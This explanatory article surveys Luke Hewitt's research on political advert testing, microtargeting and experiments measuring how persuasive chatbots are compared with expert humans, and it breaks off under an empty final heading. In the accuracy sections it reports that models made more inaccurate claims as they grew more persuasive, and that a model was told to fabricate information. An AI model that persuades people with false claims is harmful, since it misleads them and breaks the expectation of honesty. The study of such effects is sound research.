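# Luke Hewitt's research on AI persuasion and on predicting experiments with language models

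## Who Luke Hewitt is, and what tests of political adverts taught him about persuasion

Luke Hewitt is a social scientist at Stanford University who studies what changes people's beliefs and attitudes. He first studied political adverts and later turned to artificial intelligence, particularly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can write and hold a conversation. He did nearly all of this work with colleagues, who led much of it. They mainly use randomized experiments, in which they assign people to conditions by chance, for instance to watch one advert or another. Because only chance decides who sees which advert, the researchers can attribute a difference in later opinions to the advert.

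Hewitt did his doctorate in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences under the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. According to the profile *Luke Hewitt* on the website of the Stanford Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, his doctoral work was mostly on scalable Bayesian methods for explainable AI (ways of updating probabilities from evidence that still work on large problems). His thesis also included a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) of political adverts, the largest such analysis at the time. He is now a Senior Research Fellow at the Center. He also co-founded and directs Rhetorical, a research collective that helps public communication campaigns test their messages by experiment, and helps lead a health misinformation team in the Social Science Research Council's Mercury Project. He took part in the chatbot experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and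 colleagues describe in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute presents on its website.

### How an advert test works

Suppose a campaign wants to know whether a video helps its candidate. A testing firm recruits 2,000 people online and randomly assigns half to watch the video and half, the control group, to watch a public service film about texting while driving. Everyone then rates how likely they are to vote for the candidate from 0 to 10, and the analysts convert the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. The treatment effect is the average among people who saw the video minus the average in the control group. If those averages are 52 and 50, the effect is 2 percentage points. Each point is one step on the 0 to 100 scale, so the effect could come from many people becoming slightly surer of a vote they already intended, rather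 than from two viewers in a hundred changing their vote.

An advert's effect is hard to measure because people's answers vary so much. Suppose that individual answers have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 40 points, because some people are certain to vote for the candidate and others are certain not to. With 1,000 people in each group, chance will often move the measured difference by nearly 2 points, and occasionally by more than 3.5. A researcher who runs one test of this size can hardly distinguish an advert that shifts support by 2 points from one that has no effect, let alone from one that shifts it by 3. Researchers therefore need a great many tests to learn how much adverts differ.

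### The campaigns' own experiments

American campaigns had been running such tests for years but had mostly kept the results to themselves. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed a large set of these tests in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, published in the *American Political Science Review*. The data came from Swayable, a company that campaigns hire to test their adverts online. The archive holds 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, with 617 video adverts by 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. All the adverts either promoted a Democrat or attacked a Republican. Swayable shared every experiment of this type, whatever its result, which removes the usual worry that unimpressive results go unpublished.

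The estimated effects of 617 adverts would differ even if all the adverts were equally good, because each estimate carries sampling error. The team therefore split the variation into two parts:

variance of the estimates = variance of the true effects + variance from sampling error

The size of each experiment fixes the last term, and what remains is real. If, to take invented numbers, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and sampling error accounted for 2.0, the true effects would have a standard deviation of √(6.25 − 4.00) = 1.5 points. Nobody learns from this which adverts are the good ones, only how far apart good and bad ones lie. The results, in percentage points, were these ("down-ballot" means races below the presidency, such as those for Congress):

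| Elections | Vote choice: average effect | Vote choice: standard deviation of true effects | Favourability: average effect | Favourability: standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| 2020, down-ballot | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.42 | 0.85 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The average effects and the differences between adverts are both small, but the ratio between them is what matters to a campaign. On average, the standard deviation is 0.51 times the mean effect, so an advert 50% more persuasive than the typical one is not unusual. In 2018, an advert one standard deviation above the average moved vote choice by about 3.7 points, roughly four times as much as an advert one standard deviation below it, which moved it by about 0.9. The evidence that adverts differ is weaker for vote choice in the 2020 down-ballot races. The 95%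 confidence interval for the standard deviation there runs from 0 to 0.85 points, so those adverts may all have been about equally persuasive.

Hewitt and colleagues found little consistent relation between an advert's features and how well it persuaded. Some political scientists and consultants hold that attacks beat praise, that anger moves people, or that ordinary citizens make better messengers than politicians. To test such theories, research assistants watched the videos and coded them for about thirty features, including how "pushy" each advert was and how expensive it looked. The researchers then checked whether adverts with a given feature had larger effects, separately for each group of elections. Of 39 possible relationships between a feature and persuasion, only one was both consistent and statistically significant. Pushier adverts had larger effects on a candidate's favourability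 in both sets of 2020 races, but they did not reliably have larger effects on vote choice.

This null result calls for some caution, because coders agreed closely on a messenger's race or gender but poorly on pushiness, and a badly measured feature will predict badly even if the theory behind it is right. But the team found the same inconsistency among the features that coders measured well, so bad coding is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Together, the main features explained between none and a third of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. Explaining a third would be useful to a campaign if the same features kept working, but the features associated with success in 2018 were not associated with it in 2020. The campaigns also chose the features of their own adverts, so the comparison cannot show the effect of changing only an advert's tone.

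### What a test is worth

Testing adverts is worthwhile if they differ in persuasiveness and nobody can tell by looking which is best. If their effects follow a bell curve, the best of five random adverts will lie, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation 0.51 times the mean, that makes it about 59% more persuasive than the average advert. A real test will sometimes pick the wrong one, so the true gain is smaller, and both the extra adverts and the respondents cost money.

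Hewitt and colleagues put these costs into a simulation of a US Senate campaign with a media budget between $500,000 and $5 million. They started from an estimate by the political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw that television advertising wins one vote for every $200. They simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of number of adverts and number of respondents. In each experiment, the campaign picked the advert that tested best, and they counted the votes that the rest of the budget would win. The campaign did best when it spent about 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing adverts. If the adverts had been nearly identical, it would have done best to spend nothing on this.

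Rich campaigns gain most from testing adverts because they can afford larger tests and can show the winning advert to more people. In the simulation, they paid around $50 less per vote than small campaigns. The team concluded that experiments increase the influence of money in elections. Four of the paper's co-authors have a financial interest in Swayable, and Hewitt and Tappin declare that they founded an organization that does opinion research, so several of the researchers who found that testing helps campaigns stand to earn money from it. The academics analysed the raw data independently and filed their analysis plans in advance, which gives some protection against bias.

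Campaigns seem to have adopted advert testing readily. Swayable tested adverts in 6 of the 30 most closely contested House races in the 2018 cycle and in 20 of 36 before the 2022 election. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, Swayable says that in 2025 it covered the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts. It also claims that the top tenth of adverts persuade on any topic. This is a vendor's claim, and unless the analyst corrects for noise, a top tenth chosen by measured effect will include some adverts that scored well by chance.

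In the notice for his doctoral thesis defence, Hewitt called predicting which message will change someone's mind a challenge that "neither academic theory, nor campaigns themselves, have come close to solving". In the thesis, *What's at stake in political messaging?*, Hewitt (2022) also examined techniques for tailoring messages to a particular group, such as moral reframing, which means putting an argument in terms of that group's values. He found that the differences between groups that theory predicts were unreliable and changed from issue to issue.

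### Matching adverts to people

That leaves open whether data could guide the tailoring where theory fails. Microtargeting uses data about a person to choose which ready-made message they see. It became notorious after 2016, when the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim political messages at voters. In "Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg, Hewitt, Adam Berinsky and David Rand measured what microtargeting could add. MIT News describes the work in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*.

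Targeting can only help if different people respond best to different adverts. Suppose advert A moves Democrats by 4 points and Republicans by 0, while advert B moves Democrats by 1 point and Republicans by 2. If the electorate is split evenly between the parties, showing everyone A moves it by an average of 2 points, and showing everyone B moves it by 1.5. Showing A to Democrats and B to Republicans moves it by 3, which is 50% more than the best single advert.

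In 2022, the team ran experiments on two policies, an immigration bill called the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video adverts about it. The team then trained a machine learning model on their answers to predict which advert would work best for which kind of person. In the second phase, the team randomly assigned over 5,000 new participants to a control group or one of three campaign strategies. One strategy showed everybody the advert that had done best in the first phase, another showed an advert picked at random, and the third showed each person an advert the model selected based on one to four personal characteristics.

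Targeting on one characteristic, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more effective than the best single advert. That is a demanding comparison, because that advert had already won a test. Adding more characteristics, such as age or moral values, brought no further gain. One likely reason is that each added trait splits the training data into smaller groups, which makes the model's estimate of the best advert for each group noisier. A campaign with far more data might do better, but Rand pointed out to MIT News that campaigns are badly placed to collect it. A campaign seldom finds out how a viewer voted, whereas a shop can see whether a customer bought the product.

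A campaign on a third issue could not assume a 70% gain, because the benefit varied substantially between the two policies and shrank again in a second experiment about a different and less common campaign situation. The same researchers have since examined whether real electoral adverts leave as much room for targeting. In a talk, *Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting*, Tappin (2024) presented a simulation of targeting that uses the differences between groups of voters in hundreds of campaign tests.

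### From the survey to the election

All these experiments share a weakness, which is that they measure how people answer a survey straight after watching a video as part of it. At home, the same people might leave the room or look at their phones, and in the following weeks they would hear from the other side. Field experiments measure the effects of real campaigns in real elections. Pooled evidence from 49 of them gives a best estimate of zero for the effect of campaign contact and advertising on general election choices, although few of the 49 tested television or online adverts.

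Hewitt and colleagues accept that their survey figures overstate effects in the field, which is why they tied the simulation to a cost per vote from outside research. They still had to assume that the average effect and the spread between adverts shrink in the same proportion, and to their knowledge nobody has tested this. The assumption is stronger than it may seem, because it could fail even if survey and field effects were perfectly correlated. Correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, but not whether their sizes match. Suppose three adverts score 1, 2 and 3 points in a survey and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the field. Then r is 1, the field effects are a tenth the size, and testing is as worthwhile as before, relative to the budget. But r is also 1 if the field effects are 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21, and then the campaign has paid for a test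 to choose between adverts that are practically the same.

The evidence on how long effects last is more encouraging. Hewitt concluded in his thesis that online experiments detect lasting attitude change, not just a brief effect of having the topic in mind. Hewitt and colleagues also reanalysed policy adverts that other researchers had tested twice, six months apart. The adverts that did better the first time tended to do better again. This supports using a test in spring to choose an advert for autumn, but it doesn't show that people who saw the advert in spring still hold their new opinion in autumn. Neither result shows an effect on actual votes.

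The archive also has gaps. For most of its surveys, Swayable kept no record of people who quit after seeing a video, so an advert that drove its opponents out of the survey would look more persuasive than it was. Engineers could reconstruct these records for 22 studies from 2020. About 4% of people dropped out, and only one study found a significant effect of the advert on who finished. The archive includes no Republican campaigns and no elections outside the United States.

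These results raise two practical questions about AI. The first is whether an LLM can make better messages. Even if its adverts were no better on average than a consultant's, it could write many more of them, and the best of fifty drawn from the same bell curve would be roughly 115% more persuasive than the average, against 59% for the best of five. A chatbot might also adapt its arguments to each person, whereas a campaign can only choose among finished videos. The second question is whether a model could pick the best messages without testing them on anyone. Testing fifty adverts on 500 respondents each takes 25,000 people, so such a model would remove most of the expense that now holds smaller campaigns back.

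## What makes a chatbot persuasive: experiments with 77,000 people

Between December 2024 and May 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities ran three experiments on how persuasive chatbots are and what makes some more persuasive than others. Kobi Hackenburg and Ben Tappin led the work, and Hewitt helped design the experiments, train the models and analyse the data. The team published the results in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*.

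### How the experiments worked

The team recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most of them then had a typed conversation with an LLM instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The control group mostly chatted with an LLM about something uncontroversial, such as dogs or office work. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Everyone then rated the same statements again. As in the advert tests, the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

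The experiments covered 19 LLMs and 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. The published total of 76,977 participants counts people once for each experiment they joined, and 42,357 different people took part. For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose several settings, including the model, its strategy and whether it had any information about the person, so they could estimate the effect of each setting separately. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after the random assignment, at somewhat different rates across conditions, but the main results held when the team assumed that the dropouts had not changed their minds.

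### Conversations and written messages

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message by OpenAI's model GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.94 points more. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.60 more. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.

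In an earlier study, however, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration and schools, and neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a single basic argument, as Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*. Their study was much smaller, so it could more easily have missed a three-point gap. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also finds an advantage for conversation when other differences between studies are held constant, but it includes few studies.

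A month after the first experiment, the team asked participants for their opinions again. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The effect of the written message lasted better, falling from 6.1 points to 3.0, while that of the matching conversations fell from 8.8 to 3.2. Both later figures are imprecise, but conversation no longer had a clear advantage.

### Bigger models or better training

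Developers first train an LLM on a huge amount of text, and the computation this takes is the study's measure of model scale. Then, in post-training, they shape how the model behaves, for instance by teaching it to hold a helpful conversation.

To isolate the effect of scale, the team took open models, which anyone can download and modify, and gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. In the first experiment, the smallest of these models moved opinions by 1.2 points and the largest, trained with about 5,000 times as much computation, by 8.7. The team then fitted a straight line to the results of all the models, including those that companies had post-trained themselves:

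predicted effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(computation)

Each tenfold increase in computation raises the predicted effect by 1.59 points, so a hundredfold increase raises it by about 3.2 points.

Among the companies' own models, however, scale had no clear relation to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although outside estimates suggest that those two took roughly five and twelve times as much computation. In a direct comparison, it also moved opinions 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version. The team believes that the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, and concludes that better post-training is likely to increase AI's persuasiveness more than greater scale will.

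The comparison is suggestive, but the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. They also compared one unusually large gap between two versions with an average gain from scale, and another update might have made no difference. Among the open models, scale mattered more than anything else in the study. The conclusion therefore applies to future improvements to leading models, where multiplying computation by ten is expensive and a change in post-training may increase persuasiveness more.

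### How a reward model chooses replies

The researchers could control post-training directly when they did it themselves. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second LLM that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. It worked as follows:

1. The team took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each into partial conversations: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
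2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how far the person's opinion would have moved by the end. It also learned to predict the person's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which helped to stop it from memorizing the examples.
3. In the later experiments, the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies to every message from a participant.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

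This works like advert testing, except that a prediction replaces the test. If the candidates' persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the predictions are perfect, the best of 12 will be on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The gain is smaller if the predictions are poor or the candidates are similar.

Reward modelling added 2.32 points to the open models' baseline effect of 7.3. The largest percentage gain came from the smallest model the team treated this way, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and started from a low level. Its effect rose 51%, from 5.93 to 8.97 points, which matches the headline claim that post-training increased persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". A much larger Llama model gained 28%. The companies' own models gained only 0.63 points on average, or about 6%, and gained nothing in the second experiment. Hackenburg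 and colleagues suggest that these models produce more consistent replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose from.

When the reward model, a specially trained GPT-4o, chose each of its replies, the 8-billion-parameter model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's announcement, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones, but this result also relied on a large model. Training the open models instead to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made them just 0.26 points more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone with only a laptop would need a small reward model that worked as well as the large one, and the study did not test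 whether that is possible.

### What the chatbot knows about the person

Personalization had a small effect. In half of the conversations, the chatbot or the reward model received information about the participant. In the first experiment, this was the participant's initial rating and written explanation. The later experiments added details such as age, education and party. Personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and every method of personalizing added less than one point.

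Matching adverts to people could bring a much larger gain in the microtargeting study, perhaps because a video cannot change once it starts, while a chatbot given no data about people still learns about them from what they type. The 0.43 points are the gain from having information before the conversation, and adapting to the person during it may be worth more.

### Telling the chatbot to use facts

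The choice of strategy mattered more. Each chatbot received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt just told it to be as persuasive as possible, and the others described strategies from research on political persuasion. The prompt to provide facts and evidence did best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Moral reframing did worse than the basic prompt, and so did deep canvassing, which means drawing out people's own views before offering arguments. The table also shows how many fact-checkable claims the chatbots made per conversation, which the team calls information density.

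| Strategy in the prompt | Effect relative to basic prompt, all experiments (pp) | Effect relative to basic prompt, third experiment (pp) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Parliamentary debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Showing that others agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
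| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

These results apply to the strategies when LLMs use them. A story or a sympathetic question might work better from a human canvasser, because people may find it less moving when it comes from a machine.

### Does the number of claims explain persuasion?

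Prompts that led to more claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points (0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the randomized settings, and 75% among the companies' own models.

The link between claims and persuasion may not be causal, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims. A chatbot told to use evidence may also write longer replies, sound more certain or ask fewer questions, and any of these could change minds. Across only eight prompts, the correlation is 0.77 (0.76 in the team's earlier preprint), with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be very weak or almost perfect. The prompt to show that others agree produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt in the third experiment but was less persuasive.

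The prompts that left participants feeling they had learned a lot were also the persuasive ones, which fits the team's explanation. But people may say they learned a lot because they were persuaded. A cleaner test would vary the number of claims while keeping length and tone the same. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer by holding an AI to human speed and length. This removed its lead over expert debaters, but it restricted the rest of what the AI could write as well as the number of claims.

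The team estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be with the best combination of model, prompt and other settings. They trained a machine learning model to predict which combinations would persuade most, and measured the effect of the 500 most promising conversations. Each prediction came from data that excluded that conversation, so its own result could not affect whether it was selected. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average set-up, and contained 22.5 claims instead of 5.6. If the association between claims and persuasion were causal, at 0.30 points per claim, the 16.9 extra claims would account for 5.1 points, or about four fifths of the 6.5-point gap.

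That sum assumes a claim is worth the same whichever model makes it, and the third experiment suggests otherwise. In this table, the first figure in each cell is the average under the seven other prompts and the second is the result under the prompt to use facts:

| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
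| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Every model made more claims and was more persuasive when told to use facts. But Grok-3, which made the most claims, was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 or the newer version of GPT-4o.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The same table shows that every model became less accurate when it made more factual claims, which is the study's most worrying result. The team had GPT-4o extract 466,769 claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the team counted scores above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81% of the claims were accurate.

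Two professional fact-checkers also scored 198 of the messages, and the average of their scores correlated with the LLM's at 0.84. The LLM therefore ranked messages much as they did, but it could still have been too strict or too lenient overall. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this check did not cover the models that scored worst. GPT-4.5 was 70% accurate in the second experiment and 81% in the third, although both used the same issues, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than any single percentage.

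Within experiments, most settings that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. Reward modelling lowered the share of accurate claims from the open models by 2.2 percentage points. Training them to imitate earlier conversations raised it by 4.9 points and hardly affected persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor but 12.5 points less accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, 30.0% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

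The researchers tested whether falsehoods themselves persuade people or are a by-product of making so many claims. They told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information in some conversations, and compared the results with those of the ordinary prompt to use facts. Accuracy fell, and persuasion was 0.73 points lower, though that difference could be chance. This suggests that the falsehoods are a by-product, since more fabrication should have increased persuasion if falsehoods persuaded people.

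But it is a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. A change that small was unlikely to reveal the effect of false claims, even if they were quite persuasive. Comparing all the conditions in the third experiment gives better evidence. Each extra accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points, while an extra inaccurate claim was associated with almost no gain. This is again an association, and much of it may be due to Grok-3, which made many false claims and had a modest effect.

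### Tests on newer models

The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2025, and developers have since replaced them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the same prompt to use facts on later models and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. In November 2025, they ran an experiment with 6,157 people and measured how much each chatbot increased the share of people on its side of an issue. The prompt to use facts produced a larger increase than the plain prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (20 percentage points against 17) and Grok 4 (14 against 10), but a smaller one for GPT-5 (11 against 20). These estimates are imprecise, but the difference for GPT-5 is probably real, because GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the prompt to use facts in a larger experiment in August 2025.

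Chen and colleagues also had an LLM rate how much each conversation relied on sources and numbers, and the ratings were unrelated to how far opinions moved. The earlier finding could still hold, because a chatbot may offer more evidence when someone resists, which would hide any benefit. They also tested only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. But their results show that telling a model to use facts is not a reliable way to make it more persuasive. Their main analysis did not check whether the claims were true, so it can't show whether these newer models also become less accurate when they argue with more facts.

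## AI against expert persuaders, and the doubt about effects outside experiments

The experiments described so far compared chatbots with control groups, so they didn't test whether a person could have changed people's minds just as well. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM with people who earned money for persuading others. Hewitt was one of the study's 40 authors.

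### A quiz with paid persuaders

Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions online and earned money for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, illusions and future events. About a fifth of the 888 worked alone. The others exchanged messages with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. They knew only that the persuader might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

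Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when arguing for right answers and 10.3 when arguing for wrong ones. A smaller lead for right answers is to be expected, since many people would have chosen those anyway. People working alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer, compared with 78% for human persuaders, and fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong one, compared with 62% for human persuaders.

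A second model, DeepSeek v3, did less well. Its lead over the human persuaders was statistically significant only when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is also weaker, because the human conversations came from the first experiment and the DeepSeek conversations came from a later one.

Claude's lead shrank by about one point per question during the quiz, from about 13 points at the start to roughly 4 by the tenth question. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had once stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made no significant difference. People seem to have learned to distrust Claude after catching it arguing for a wrong answer, which may make it harder to mislead the same audience repeatedly.

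However, these human persuaders were not hard to beat. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, and nobody had selected them for their skill at persuasion.

### Debaters and canvassers

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against stronger human opponents. They released the study in June 2026 and later retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Hewitt contributed to the design and advised on the statistics. The team filed its plans in advance and ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

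The first three experiments worked much like the *Levers* experiments, but with ten positions on British policy and conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI was one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prompted to persuade with information, the strategy that had worked best in the team's earlier experiments. On average, the AI moved opinions by about 12.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did.

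| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Knew the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

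The tournament had four rounds and 1,154 contestants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted on the ten issues, choosing the ones they thought they could argue best. The median canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations. In each of the three skilled groups, the four most persuasive people won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters and tournament performers also earned a bonus for every conversation, and the bonus was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI.

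An average can hide a few exceptional individuals, so the team estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 laypeople and debaters. None exceeded the AI's. The best was a debater who reached 9.9 points after coaching, 4.0 below the AI. Nobody held enough conversations for a precise figure, so the team adjusted each person's estimate towards their group's average, which could make an exceptional persuader look ordinary. But even without that adjustment, fewer people seemed to beat the AI than chance alone would produce.

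The result applies to typed conversations between strangers. Debaters train to speak in front of judges and canvassers work face to face, and neither group could paste in prepared text. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better in speech or in person, but cite earlier studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

### Coaching the people and slowing the AI

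To try to close the gap, the team brought 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 in the debaters' first experiment.

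In the same round, some participants talked to a version of the AI that the researchers had made wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words per reply, close to the debaters' 95 seconds and 54 words. Normally the AI answered in under a second with an average of 294 words. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

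This is better evidence than the earlier correlation between claims and persuasion. The experiment randomly assigned participants to the ordinary AI or the slowed one, and both used the same models and basic strategy, so the restriction on speed and length must have caused the 4.2-point difference between them.

It is less clear that the number of claims was the reason. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points out of 100, nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. Both results fit the team's explanation. But coaching had raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made only four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them. The debaters may have chosen better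 claims or had some other advantage that made up for making fewer.

Confident wording is a weaker explanation. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than its human rivals, and suggested that this might partly explain its lead. In the later contest, the AI used fewer such words than the people but still won.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated (r = 0.05) to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. In the *Levers* experiments, an extra inaccurate claim added almost nothing to persuasion, so the two studies' results conflict on whether false claims persuade.

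### Real money

The fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation with a persuader, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

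Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. The canvassers' figure is imprecise (1.5 to 11.6), so the difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is more certain than the ratio. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

A participant who wants to please the researchers can move a slider for free, but a donation costs money, so the result makes it harder to dismiss the effects on opinion as politeness. It also shows that the AI's lead extends beyond arguments about policy. But the sum at stake was only a fraction of a pound. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) doubts that we can learn much about real donations from such small gifts.

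In September 2026, the team contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions, most of them about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect, about a seventh of the original, suggests that it changed some minds for at least most of a year. People from the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

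### How people received the findings

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in response to the study in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that people will have to choose what to do with this technology, and that declining to choose is also a choice. The psychologist Tom Stafford was more optimistic in a commentary that Glyn Moody quotes in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). Stafford argued that if AI persuades by supplying facts, this is good news about human reasonableness, because what people can be talked into will depend on what can reasonably be claimed about the world. His argument holds only if the AI's claims are true or people can recognize false ones, which participants in these experiments mostly couldn't do.

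Stafford also argued that people can decline to listen. The researchers paid participants to hold a conversation, whereas a campaign would have to find people willing to hold one for free. The *Levers* team had already called this a "critical bottleneck" in its paper, saying it was unclear how many people would sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes this doubt the centre of his argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He accepts the experimental results but says that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which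 a better chatbot does not reduce.

### How many voters would have the conversation?

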